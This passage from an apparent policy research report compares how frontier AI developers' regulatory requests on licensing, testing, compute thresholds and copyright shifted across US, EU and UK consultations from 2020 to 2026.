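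Microsoft also narrowed its support for licensing. In 2023 it recommended licensing requirements for foundation models and infrastructure providers, according to Search Engine Journal. That July, in a list of voluntary commitments, Microsoft (2023) promised to "support the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models. In its 2024 filing, Microsoft recommended mainly voluntary frameworks and international standards. It said that certain capabilities, such as a serious ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "could trigger" obligations, and it mentioned licensing only as one example. Microsoft argued that the potential harm in those cases might be so great that the government should respond the same way whether or not the weights were open.

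Anthropic asked for the most in 2023. Anthropic wanted the government to require developers to:

- disclose how they evaluated their models, and the results, at least to the government
- register large training runs confidentially before starting them
- meet strict standards for secure software development
- let outsiders try to break advanced models before release, a practice called red teaming
- test models against an agreed risk threshold
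- halt deployment and notify regulators if a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient.

The last three of the six duties Anthropic asked for in 2023 depended on unfinished work. Anthropic wanted good outside red teaming to be available before it became compulsory, and more research before the government set a risk threshold. Its one request in 2025 was conditional in the same way, so its position on compulsory testing changed less than the fall from six duties to one suggests. The bigger change is that it no longer asked for disclosure, registration and software security, which could have started sooner.

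Google's and Meta's positions offer little evidence of a general retreat from binding rules. In 2023, Search Engine Journal reported, Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which existing regulators would oversee AI in their own sectors with guidance from a central agency such as NIST. In 2024 Google suggested that dangerous capabilities could trigger additional testing requirements and stronger cybersecurity, but it left open whether these would be legal duties. In 2025 it asked for voluntary tests. Meta already opposed new "hard law" in 2024, except on privacy, where it wanted all developers to have the same minimum obligations. Neither company is known to have asked for licensing, so neither had a known request to drop.

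### Weighing the explanations

The simplest explanation for the fall in safety content is that the government asked different questions. NTIA asked about risks and safeguards in 2024, while the 2025 request covered all of AI policy. Anthropic's filings provide a rough check because safety is central to how the company presents itself, and it is the company least likely to have lost interest in the subject. The proportion of its filings devoted to safety still fell from about 75% in 2023 to at most 30% in 2025. If the broader request could cut Anthropic's proportion by more than half, it could also explain much of the fall at OpenAI and Google. The check is imperfect because Anthropic may also have toned down its filing for the new administration.

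OpenAI and Microsoft asked for fewer binding duties in 2024 than in 2023, and differences in NTIA's questions do not easily explain the change. NTIA clearly invited requests for legal duties both times. In 2023 it asked whether accountability measures should be voluntary or mandatory, and in 2024 it asked about "voluntary, domestic regulatory, and international mechanisms". The 2024 inquiry was about open weights, so the companies may have thought that a licence to develop any powerful model was off topic. But OpenAI did not limit its 2024 comments to open models. It argued that risk assessments made sense whether or not a developer planned to release the weights.

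The change of administration cannot explain this earlier shift either, because Joe Biden was president when companies filed in both 2023 and 2024. It probably explains some of the 2025 shift. The Trump administration's stated views gave companies an obvious reason to avoid the word "safety" in their filings, and use of the word fell most at Google, which had used it freely a year earlier.

Biden's October 2023 executive order may be another reason for the 2024 shift. It required developers to report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure Anthropic had suggested that June as a plausible threshold for registration. By March 2024, companies that wanted the government to know about large training runs already had much of what they had asked for. The order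 does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the requests did not return in full after Trump revoked it in January 2025. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, only Anthropic then asked for a legal duty, and it concerned testing.

Some of the change was in vocabulary. OpenAI's 2024 filing opened with "There are many paths to safe and beneficial AI." When it announced its Action Plan proposals a year later, OpenAI (2025) wrote of "freedom of intelligence", meaning people's freedom to use AI and benefit from it. Lehane's cover letter began with a passage from Trump's executive order about "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". But replacing "safety" with "security" explains only part of the fall in safety content, because the 2025 filings also devoted less space to the subject, whichever word they used. The change in wording explains the most for Anthropic,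 which kept its requests on testing and laboratory security.

There is still a real change in what OpenAI and Microsoft were willing to request. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI on pre-release testing, because the government asked about it in both 2023 and 2024 and OpenAI supported it both times. In 2023 OpenAI tied testing to a licence, while in 2024 it praised a voluntary approach, so the level of obligation changed even though the measure and the president were the same and the prompt was similar. OpenAI may have decided that licensing would not work, that Congress would never pass it, or that it would cost too much, so the change does not show that anyone there had become less worried.

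### What companies volunteered

Some of the safety content in 2023 and 2024 was unprompted, so the government's questions cannot explain it. In 2023, for example, NTIA asked how intellectual property and contracts might help or hinder accountability, and Anthropic used its answer to recommend whistleblower protections. None of the 11 NTIA questions that Anthropic reprinted mentioned registration or licensing, so requests for either may also have been unprompted.

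In 2024 Microsoft recommended that developers prepare for incidents, including the theft of an advanced model by a foreign state, though none of NTIA's questions had mentioned incidents. Microsoft cited the reporting rules for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as one example to learn from. NTIA closed by inviting respondents to raise other issues, and Google asked it to track how AI agents would affect risk.

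In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI and Google made unprompted requests on preemption and liability, while their requests on testing, like Anthropic's, fell under topics the government had listed. This suggests OpenAI and Google prioritized relief from legal burdens over new safety measures, but it is weaker evidence that their priorities had changed. In 2024, before the second Trump administration, Google had already asked NTIA to place liability as close as possible to the end user. Meta, which also supported preemption in 2025, had already wanted federal legislation in 2024 to avoid conflicting state rules.

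Incident reporting would be a good test for a fuller study. Anthropic supported a framework for reporting safety incidents in 2023, and Microsoft raised incident response in 2024. The Action Plan request did not list the topic either. If neither company raised it in 2025, it would be hard to attribute the change to the government's questions, although the page limit could have contributed.

Other evidence could separate the explanations more clearly:

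- If the new administration caused the change, the same company should have asked for stronger rules in filings to other governments during the same months.
- If companies only changed their vocabulary, coders who see the filings with "safety" and "security" blacked out should find about as much safety content as before.
- If the questions caused the change, safety content should rise again when the Trump administration asks about safety.
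- If a company really changed its position, it should keep asking for the weaker rule even when the government asks directly about a stronger one.

### Filings after March 2025

The two later US requests are useful because the same administration issued both but asked about very different things. In September 2025, OSTP asked which federal rules hindered AI. The question invited complaints about regulation, so it would not be surprising if responses contained little about safety. If a company requested a new safety duty anyway, that would be strong evidence of its priorities, because the request would go against the consultation's purpose.

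OpenAI's filing of 27 October 2025 shows why a search for "security" would be no better than a search for "safety". In a passage about electricity, Lehane called power "a strategic asset" that supports "economic competitiveness, technological leadership, and national security". A coder who counted every mention of national security as safety content would include this passage, although it asks for more energy and has nothing to do with preventing severe harm. Its wording also echoes the executive order that Lehane had quoted in March, so it is better evidence of how OpenAI addressed the administration than of how much the company worried about risk.

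CAISI's 2026 request on AI agents was closer to the subjects NTIA had covered in 2024, and Anthropic responded by discussing agents that pursue the wrong goal. Safety content had therefore returned in at least one developer's filing, including material on loss of control, which had barely featured in Anthropic's 2025 filing.

Anthropic's detailed answer supports the view that the government's questions explain much of the low level of safety content in 2025. The administration was the same, but this time it had asked about a technical risk. The answer does not show that companies had become more willing to raise safety themselves, because the notice prompted the discussion. It also does not show a return to binding duties, since CAISI was not proposing rules.

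Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also filed in the 2026 docket. The index by Wallsten and Oh Lam lists the questions each company answered, but not how much it wrote about severe risks or what level of obligation it supported. Coding the filings for both would show whether the return of safety content went beyond Anthropic. Google's filing would be especially useful because the company had raised the risks of agents unprompted in 2024 and could now answer a direct question about them. In OpenAI's and Microsoft's filings, any passages on compulsory testing or licensing would be the most informative, because both companies had played down those measures by 2024. Proposals that companies made outside consultations in autumn 2026 are not a substitute for these filings, because they did not answer the same questions.

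## Comparing US filings with EU filings

If developers asked for fewer safety duties in 2025 mainly because Donald Trump was president, they should have asked other governments for stronger ones that year. The European Union is a good place to check because it already has a binding law, the AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act regulates AI mostly by how people use it, but its Chapter V also puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. Most must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them for severe risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, measured in floating-point operations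 (FLOPs).

Google and Meta are the only frontier developers whose 2025 EU filings have been found, and both asked for looser rules there too. The Trump administration was therefore probably not the only reason for the two companies' requests in Washington. This evidence is weak, though, because the European Commission had asked how to simplify its digital rules, a question unlikely to draw requests for new obligations.

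### Matching passages

Whole filings from two jurisdictions differ in too many ways to compare directly. It is better to compare pairs of passages in which one company addresses the same topic:

1. Find the company's passage on the topic in each filing. The filings should be less than a year apart, and the researcher should note any new law or important model released in between.
2. Record what each government asked, and whether the topic was asked, listed or unprompted.
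3. Record the law already in force in each place.
4. Decide whether the company could have made the same request to both governments. A difference counts as tailoring, meaning that the company fitted its request to the reader, only if it could.

The best evidence for the last step is another respondent's request in the same docket, because if one company made the request, its rivals could have made it too.

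The third step prevents false positives. For example, Google asked the EU to let developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in any AI system, because the AI Act allows this only for high-risk systems. The United States has no general federal law restricting such data, so Google had no reason to make the same request there.

Coders should also record whether the two requests are compatible. They should code the company's reasons separately, because a company can make the same request of every government but give each one a different reason.

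### The EU consultations

The Commission has consulted on AI rules at least six times since 2020. In the table, "unknown" again means no evidence has turned up either way.

| Subject | Open for responses | Frontier developers' filings |
|---|---|---|
| Options for regulating AI | 20 February to 14 June 2020 | Unknown |
| Proposal for the AI Act | 2021 | Unknown |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2024 | Google commented, no text; others unknown |
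| Guidelines on general-purpose models | Spring 2025 | Unknown |
| Simplifying digital rules: call for evidence | 16 September to 14 October 2025 | Google and Meta; others unknown |
| Simplifying digital rules: the Commission's proposals | Until 11 March 2026 | Unknown |

*AIAL's Comments to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus* (Pandit, 2025) gives the dates of the 2025 call. It describes a six-week consultation, although the two dates are four weeks apart. Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026), a German commentary on the proposals, gives the 2026 deadline.

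The EU's 2024 consultation questionnaire, reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder Consultation Future-Proof AI Act*, explicitly invited providers of general-purpose models to respond. Google mentioned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it had submitted comments, but these may have concerned a later draft of the code.

Trade associations fill part of the gap. In its answer to the 2024 questionnaire, SIIA supported model cards (short, standard descriptions of a model) but warned that rigid transparency rules could expose trade secrets. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, asked first for more realistic deadlines in its requests on the AI part of the simplification proposals.

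The copies of Google's and Meta's filings come from the German parliament's lobby register, where organisations post papers they have sent to politicians. The register has EU filings that are hard to find elsewhere, but its copies may differ from the versions the Commission received. Google's 22-page paper, for example, went to members of the Bundestag on 23 October, nine days after the Commission's deadline (Lobbyregister, 2025).

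The register also contains some evidence that Google already wanted simpler EU digital laws before the Commission's call. Google Germany's entry, Lobbyregister's *Plädoyer für die Vereinfachung bestehender Digitalgesetze auf europäischer Ebene* (2026), is dated 28 June 2024, more than a year before the call. Its title calls for simplifying existing EU digital laws instead of adding new ones. But the description mentions the Commission's later proposals, so Google has edited the entry since, and the title may be newer than the date.

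### A matched pair: Google on compute thresholds

In 2025, Google wrote to the US government and the EU, seven months apart, about how the law should identify the AI models that need extra rules.

| | To Washington, March 2025 | To Brussels, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's question | Priority actions for American dominance in AI | How to simplify EU digital rules |
| Prompt | Listed, as regulation and technical standards | Listed, as AI |
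| Law in force | No federal threshold | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOPs |
| Request | In many cases, prefer technical standards to thresholds in law (p. 7) | Raise the threshold to 10^26 and consider adding a test of capabilities |
| Reason | Standards keep up with technology better | The current figure catches models behind the frontier and misses efficient ones |

Google could have made the same request to both the Commission and the US government, so the difference between its filings counts as tailoring under the fourth step. In the same call, Meta asked the Commission to remove the threshold altogether, so Google could have done so too. The US request for ideas was open enough for Google to propose a threshold of 10^26.

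Google's requests to the US and the EU differ but are compatible. It told Washington only that standards "may be better" than thresholds "in many instances", which leaves room for a threshold in some laws. It also made the same complaint in both places, that technology changes faster than a number written into law. However, both requests would also keep legal duties low. Google discouraged a new threshold in the United States and wanted an existing one in the EU to cover fewer models.

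Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOPs would remove the presumption of systemic risk from a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, five times the current threshold. However, Google's *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025) also suggests a process for identifying models that perform as well as those above 10^26 FLOPs but needed less computing power, for example because they learned from a larger model's answers. This could bring some smaller models under the rules. Coders should record it as a separate, hedged recommendation, because Google asked the Commission only to find out whether such a process was possible.

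The filings' copyright passages also need to be read together. In its US filing, Google asked the government to preserve fair use and exceptions for text and data mining (p. 5). In its EU filing, it asked that the AI Act's copyright duties apply only where EU copyright law governs the conduct in question. Meta (2025) made a similar request in its EU filing (pp. 11–12), having asked the US government for an executive order on fair use. If both governments agreed, a company could train a model in the United States under American copyright rules and then sell it in Europe without having followed European ones. The requests differ, but they don't count as tailoring because they are two parts of one plan.

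### What the companies wanted from the EU

The next table compares the two filings with a paper that OpenAI sent privately to EU officials in 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft.

| Topic | Google, 2025 | Meta, 2025 | OpenAI, 2022 (private paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Keep, for fewer models | Remove all of Chapter V | Exempt developers that assess and reduce misuse |
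| Evaluation | No request | Remove the duty; no agreed standards exist | By the developer, periodically |
| Disclosure | Six months to prepare for transparency duties | Remove documentation duties | Rely on the draft's rules on labelling AI content |
| Compute threshold | Raise to 10^26 FLOPs | Remove | None in the draft |

Google described its proposals as "not an overhaul". Meta sought an overhaul, asking the EU to pause the whole Act and to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Meta called the current duties "safety theater" (p. 11) that would cost millions of euros without reducing risk, and wrote that the systemic risks behind them had "not materialised" (p. 5).

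Meta objected to the threshold partly because estimates of training compute are uncertain, and pointed out that the Commission's own guidelines allow a 30% margin (p. 7). That uncertainty matters for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs but not for one at 5 × 10^25, which would be over the threshold even with a 30% error. Meta's stronger objection is that compute does not measure harm. A huge translation model could be fairly safe, while a small model built for influence operations might not be (p. 9). But this is as much a reason to add other tests, as Google suggested, as it is to drop the threshold.

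Meta took a consistent position on evaluation in its US and EU filings. It told NTIA in 2024 that it was too early to require specific tests, and told the Commission in 2025 that the Act required standardised methods that did not yet exist. The filings are too far apart in time for a proper comparison, but there is no sign that Meta tailored its position to each government.

Outside evaluation is harder to compare because neither Google nor Meta made a separate request about it in the parts of their filings on general-purpose models. The Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, and the code of practice also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions. Google agreed to sign the code, although it remained concerned that the code and the Act would slow AI in Europe. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company also intended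 to sign. Meta declined, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta won't implement voluntary AI guidelines proposed by EU* (2025) reported.

Google and OpenAI had asked Washington for voluntary testing a few months earlier. Signing the code does not contradict that request, because the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs, and the code is one way to meet them. A company can accept the code under an existing law and still use its filings to ask for the law it would like. In OpenAI (2026), a policy paper outside any consultation, the company took a similar approach, noting that it was the first American developer to sign and also calling for "continued discipline around regulatory simplification".

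The most practical complaints concerned disclosure. Google objected that a second code, on telling people when content is AI-generated, could arrive less than a month before the duty began, and it wanted at least six months between the two. Meta argued that the official template for summarising training data demanded commercially sensitive information (p. 10). Requests for more time should be coded separately from requests for less disclosure, even though both would delay or reduce what the public learns.

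Meta tailored its reasons to each government. In its US filing, Platformer reported, Meta used DeepSeek's success to argue for open models in the race with China. In its EU filing, it cited DeepSeek R1 as proof that compute is a poor measure of capability (p. 7). It also presented China, a rival in the US filing, as an example for Europe, listing it among the countries "focused on enabling opportunity, not constraining it" (p. 5). Meta gave American deregulation as another reason for Europe to change course, seven months after asking Washington for lighter rules.

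### Business and other respondents in 2020

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) covers the 2020 consultation that preceded the AI Act and is the best available baseline for these requests.

The Commission received 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. They used only the answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important), and did not code any text. Six questions covered concerns, such as risks to safety, discrimination and decisions nobody can explain. Six more covered possible legal requirements, such as good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The researchers averaged each set of six to give every respondent two scores, then used regression to estimate the average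 for each group.

| Group | Respondents | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than every other group and less keen on mandatory requirements, though they still rated those requirements as more than "important" on average. The gap between businesses and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Between the countries with the weakest and strongest sectors, the predicted score for businesses fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 on concern and from 4.4 to 4.1 on requirements.

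That last result compares businesses based in different countries. All 505 respondents were addressing the same Commission, so the result doesn't show whether a business adjusts what it says to different governments.

The scores on the second measure also don't show how strict a company wants a rule to be. A company could rate human oversight as "very important" and still want a very light rule on it. Most answers are near the top of the scale, so the scores can't distinguish the strongest supporters either. The written comments show more conflict. CCIA Europe, for example, told the Commission that strict liability for AI, meaning liability without proof of fault, would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

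Tallberg and colleagues also found that technology businesses scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. They conclude that technology businesses wanted equally stringent rules. That conclusion is too strong, because the sample had only 52 technology businesses and could easily have missed a real difference.

Meta's 2025 request to remove an entire set of duties seems far from the average business answer in the 2020 consultation. However, that consultation took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and none of the 12 questions in the study covered duties specific to general-purpose models. The 2020 answers show that most businesses accepted some mandatory rules on AI, but they don't show whether those businesses would have accepted Chapter V.

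### OpenAI's 2022 paper

In September 2022, OpenAI sent a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act to officials at the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments. The paper became public in June 2023, when TIME published it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). Perrigo had obtained it through freedom of information requests. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its views.

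OpenAI's paper is not a filing, because it has no docket, no rivals answered the same questions, and OpenAI had no reason to expect journalists to read it. It belongs under its own heading in a corpus, such as "private paper, later disclosed", and should not be counted as a filing.

OpenAI made four main requests:

- Developers of general-purpose systems should escape the rules for high-risk AI if they prohibit high-risk uses, periodically assess possible misuse and take reasonable steps against it.
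- Parliament should drop an amendment that would have made systems high-risk if their text could pass for human writing. OpenAI preferred to rely on a separate rule about labelling AI-generated content.
- Developers should be able to make safety improvements without a new official assessment, but should reverse a change and have it assessed if it turned out to cause harm.
- The high-risk categories for education and employment should cover decisions about people, not help with writing exam questions or job descriptions.

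OpenAI had a good argument for the first request. The draft already exempted developers that prohibited high-risk uses, but withdrew the exemption if they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. This discouraged developers from looking for misuse, since what they found could end their exemption, whereas OpenAI's version rewarded them for looking.

TIME's article leaves out these proposed conditions, which makes OpenAI's request seem simpler than it was. The headline is still fair, since the paper's proposal would have reduced OpenAI's duties. The conditions were light because each developer would have assessed its own systems and decided what counted as reasonable, with no outside check. Speaking to TIME, Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". Under the model codebook, the request counts as a conditional exemption rather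 than a call for no duties.

TIME contrasted the paper with the public calls for regulation that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was making in 2023. OpenAI's filing to NTIA that June contrasts with the paper in a similar way, because it supported licences for the most capable future models. The two documents are only nine months apart, but the comparison fails the first step of the method because OpenAI wrote to the EU about existing systems such as GPT-3 and to NTIA about more powerful ones that did not exist yet. OpenAI could consistently want light rules for the existing systems and licences for the future ones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in between and may have changed the company's views.

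The contrast with the companies' usual public language is still worth investigating. Perrigo quotes a Commission source as saying that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like" at a meeting in June 2022. A fair test would need OpenAI's 2023 advice to the EU on foundation models, a new category for powerful general-purpose systems. A spokesperson told TIME that the company supported adding the category, but did not say which duties the company wanted it to carry.

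TIME also called the lobbying an apparent success, because the text that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked. But Microsoft and Google had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses. The US government took a similar position in October 2022, a month after OpenAI's paper.

### Asking Washington to resist foreign rules

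Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes an informal diplomatic paper setting out the American position. In it, the Biden administration warned that making all general-purpose providers follow the Act's risk-management rules would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". The US government was therefore resisting EU rules on general-purpose AI well before Trump returned to office.

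In March 2025, Google urged the Trump administration to combat "restrictive foreign AI barriers that hinder American exports and innovation" and to put strong digital trade rules in future trade agreements (p. 2). The summary of its filing does not name the EU, but the EU had the most extensive AI law of any large American export market. Seven months later, Google told the European Commission that it was committed to "constructive work" with it and warned that new trade or regulatory barriers would hurt Europe's competitiveness.

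The requests are compatible, and Google wanted fewer barriers in both. It advised Brussels on what was good for Europe, but proposed that Washington use American trade policy to get a similar result. This difference does not count as tailoring under the fourth step, because Google could not sensibly have asked the Commission to combat foreign barriers to American exports. It still matters, because a study of EU filings alone would miss one of the ways Google sought to change EU rules.

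The model codebook would put Google's request under "Other", where it would be easy to overlook. A comparison across jurisdictions should give it a separate code with a precise target, such as "the US government should oppose other governments' AI rules". The code should also cover milder versions in EU filings. Meta, for example, wrote that the AI Act should respect "the territorial integrity of its allies" (p. 5), presenting its own objection to the law as a dispute between governments.

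## Comparing US filings with UK filings

The United Kingdom had no law on general-purpose models when frontier developers wrote to it, so they were commenting on rules that did not exist yet, as in the United States. The method used for the EU filings gives six matched pairs, none involving Anthropic. In each pair, one company addressed the same topic in both countries less than a year apart. Three pairs compare two written texts: OpenAI on regulation, OpenAI on copyright, and Google on copyright. The other three are weaker because they compare what Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft told a committee in person with what they later wrote to NTIA.

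These pairs are little evidence that companies ask each government for something different. Google's copyright requests are the best candidate, and there is a good commercial explanation for them. OpenAI's and Microsoft's requests changed over time rather than between countries.

### Where the UK filings are

| UK occasion | Dates | Frontier developers | Where the texts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation white paper | From March 2023 | Unknown | None found |
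| House of Lords inquiry into large language models | Deadline 5 September 2023 | Google and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Committee's website, as LLM0095, LLM0093, LLM0087 and LLM0113 |
| Copyright and AI consultation | 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 | Google, OpenAI; others unknown | Commons science committee's website; OpenAI's website |
| Parliamentary inquiries of 2026 | Various | Google in person and by letter; other filings unknown | Committees' websites |

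The inquiry's official page, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, gives the 2023 deadline. The committee's final report, House of Lords (2024), lists everyone who gave evidence, and Anthropic is not among them. Anthropic's entry for this inquiry can therefore change from "unknown" to "did not file", unless the committee withheld a filing. For Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, the comparisons below use their witnesses' testimony and the committee's summary of their filings.

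### How inquiries and ministries differ

The Lords committee published six broad questions, such as how large language models would develop over three years and whether they needed tailored regulation. None was about copyright. The copyright consultation was much more directed. The government set out four options, numbered 0 to 3, and asked whether respondents agreed that Option 3, its own preference, was best. Answers to that question are easy to code for stance, but companies could also see which answer the government preferred.

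A committee normally publishes the filings it accepts, but Google's and OpenAI's answers to the copyright consultation became public because the Commons science committee intervened. Mann (2025) reported in *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright* that both companies had declined to send anyone to a joint Commons session on the subject in February 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, then sent them four questions and gave them three weeks to reply, according to Broadcast's *Select committee chair seeks answers from Google and OpenAI*. Both replied on 2 April. *UK AI and copyright consultation*, a comparison of the two responses by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the companies published their responses at the committee's request.

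OpenAI's full response proposed three conditions on the copyright exception it wanted. The short public introduction, *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025), says only that the government could balance AI development against harm to copyright owners. A coder who used the web page would record "support" instead of "support with conditions".

The biggest difference is that a UK parliamentary committee can repeat a question when a developer doesn't answer it. In 2023 Lord Foster asked witnesses from Meta and Microsoft whether developers should pay for copyrighted works used to train commercial models. When the Microsoft witness gave no clear answer, he pressed for one and still did not get it. In a written filing, the same evasion would look as if the company had not addressed the question at all. Committees also follow up by letter. A letter on the UK Parliament website shows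 that in April 2026 Google sent the science committee further information that the committee had requested at a hearing the month before.

OpenAI largely avoided this kind of questioning in 2023. It was due to appear before the Lords on 21 November, four days after its board dismissed Sam Altman, but sent nobody. The chair said she still expected its evidence. OpenAI's filing to the inquiry (OpenAI, 2024) is dated 5 December 2023, three months after the deadline. In it, the company answers four questions that closely follow those the committee had put to Google DeepMind at the hearing, so the filing is in effect a written substitute for testimony. The chair had also planned to ask whether OpenAI would carry out a reported threat to leave the EU over the AI Act, but this was not one of the four questions and OpenAI did not address it.

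### What developers told the Lords

Microsoft's Owen Larter and Meta's Rob Sherman appeared together before the UK's Communications and Digital Committee on 14 November 2023, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind appeared a week later. The committee's transcripts of the two sessions are both titled *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). The UK had just set up its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

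| Topic | OpenAI (written) | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Risks grow as models become more capable | Present and longer-term risks both need attention | Superintelligence is far off; name specific risks | Future models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons |
| UK AI Safety Institute | Support; it could fill a gap in testing for dangerous capabilities | Support; outside assessment is very valuable | Use its work to identify specific risks and ways to reduce them | Support; work with the US institute |
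| New legislation | Rules that encourage safety; no specific duty | Rules by sector, in proportion to risk | Documented assessments before release; no licences | Licences for the most capable models and the computing behind them |
| Open models | Not asked, not mentioned | Support for many, with caution | Support, with exceptions | Support, but probably not for the riskiest future models |

All four companies welcomed the institute, and none asked Parliament to make its tests compulsory. They similarly supported government testing in the United States. Microsoft and Google have since agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. There is no sign that either company favoured one government over the other on testing.

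### Licences: OpenAI and Microsoft

In June 2023, OpenAI told NTIA that it supported licences for the most capable future models. It did not mention licences in its filing to the Lords that December, 176 days later, or in its second filing to NTIA in March 2024, another 113 days later. On this point, the UK filing matches the US filing closer to it in date.

OpenAI's UK filing also left out licences, which weakens two explanations for their absence in March 2024, NTIA's focus on open weights and President Biden's executive order. The Lords asked OpenAI whether "further regulatory intervention" was needed and what it should look like, and licences would have been an obvious answer. The order made developers report to the US government, not the British one, so it is a poor reason for leaving licences out of advice to Parliament.

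OpenAI more likely dropped the idea by December 2023 than left it out only to suit a British government that called its own approach "pro-innovation". If that were the only reason, the request should have returned in the next US filing, but it did not. The closest OpenAI came to requesting a duty was a remark that better tests would help determine which systems should face "heightened safety obligations". Under the model codebook, the level requested is unclear.

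OpenAI used the word "safety" about 22 times in this filing of roughly 1,500 words, by a hand count that excludes headings and the committee's questions. The rate was about 15 uses per 1,000 words, compared with 4.1 in June 2023 and 1.8 in March 2024. Four of the 22 uses are in names such as "AI Safety Institute", and the committee had asked directly about catastrophic risk. Even so, OpenAI made no clear request for a legal duty in this filing, although it used the word most often here and much less in the filing where it supported licences.

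Microsoft kept calling for licensing for longer. Larter told the Lords that a developer of a highly capable model should have to show that it had tested the model thoroughly and dealt with the risks it found, protect the model from theft, and share information with governments. Companies running the supercomputers that train and operate such models would need licences too. A few weeks earlier, before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft had also supported a coordinated global licensing regime, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

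This was also close to Microsoft's June 2023 request to NTIA for licences, as reported by Search Engine Journal. The difference appears only in Microsoft's *Request for Comment (RFC) on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which it filed with NTIA four months after Larter's appearance. That filing described licences as only one possible response to certain capabilities.

The June 2023 filing makes it unlikely that Microsoft wanted strict rules in Britain and light ones at home, although the Lords testimony and the March 2024 filing alone could suggest that. Either Microsoft changed its mind over the winter or it thought licences were less relevant to a consultation on open weights. Biden's executive order does not seem to have changed Microsoft's position immediately, because Larter praised the order to the committee two weeks after it appeared and still asked for licences.

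Microsoft also took a milder tone on open models with NTIA than with the Lords. Larter told the Lords that it might well be inappropriate to release some highly capable models openly. In its March 2024 filing to NTIA, the company criticised "binary public/non-public decisions" and suggested phased releases, in which a developer starts with a small group and watches for problems. The two positions are compatible, since both call for more caution as risk rises.

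### Assessments and open models: Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta's testimony looks at first like a better case of tailoring. Sherman objected to licences because only large companies could easily manage them. When Baroness Harding asked what he would prefer, he described a system with clear standards, under which companies would be "required to meet those standards and document that they have done so" and a regulator could check their work afterwards. That would be a binding duty, but four months later Meta told NTIA that it opposed binding rules on the technology "at this time".

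Meta could have proposed the same system to NTIA, which had asked about both voluntary and regulatory approaches. But Sherman's proposal depended on standards that nobody had agreed yet, so it was consistent with Meta still arguing in March 2024 that it was too early to require specific tests. The setting may also matter, because Sherman was sitting beside a witness who wanted licences, and documented self-assessment was the lighter proposal.

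Sherman cited EU proposals as an example of assessments without licences. In October 2025, Meta asked the European Commission to remove the AI Act's duty to evaluate models. The two statements are two years apart, too far to treat as a matched pair, but they are a good reason not to assume that a company will support its preferred alternative to a stricter rule once that alternative becomes law.

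Meta made much the same case on open models in both countries, arguing that outsiders find flaws, small businesses gain access, and a developer should sometimes hold a model back. It was more direct in writing about whether a model can be recalled, acknowledging in its NTIA filing that no known method was reliable. When the Lords chair asked whether a company could recall an unsafe model, Meta's Sherman talked about checks before release, guidance for businesses and licence terms.

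Google's positions in the two countries hardly differ. Ghahramani told the Lords that AI needed regulation and that the harder question was how to regulate it well. He wanted rules suited to each sector, as Google had proposed to NTIA in June 2023. In their filings to the Lords, Google and Microsoft supported open models in general but wanted more safeguards for powerful ones, according to the committee's report. Google gave NTIA a more detailed version of that view, proposing a presumption against releasing some future models.

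Ghahramani added a reason that suited his audience, which had heard many complaints from authors and publishers. He said copyright holders would find it harder to protect their rights if every model had open weights, because anyone can do what they like with a released model.

### Copyright as a consistency check

Copyright is a good basis for comparison because Google and OpenAI addressed it in both countries within about three weeks in early 2025. American developers rely on fair use, while UK law has a specific exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections of material) that covers only non-commercial research. The UK consultation offered four choices: no change (Option 0), licences in all cases (Option 1), a broad exception (Option 2), or an exception that let rights holders opt out and required developers to be transparent (Option 3).

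| | To the UK government, February 2025 | To the US government, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
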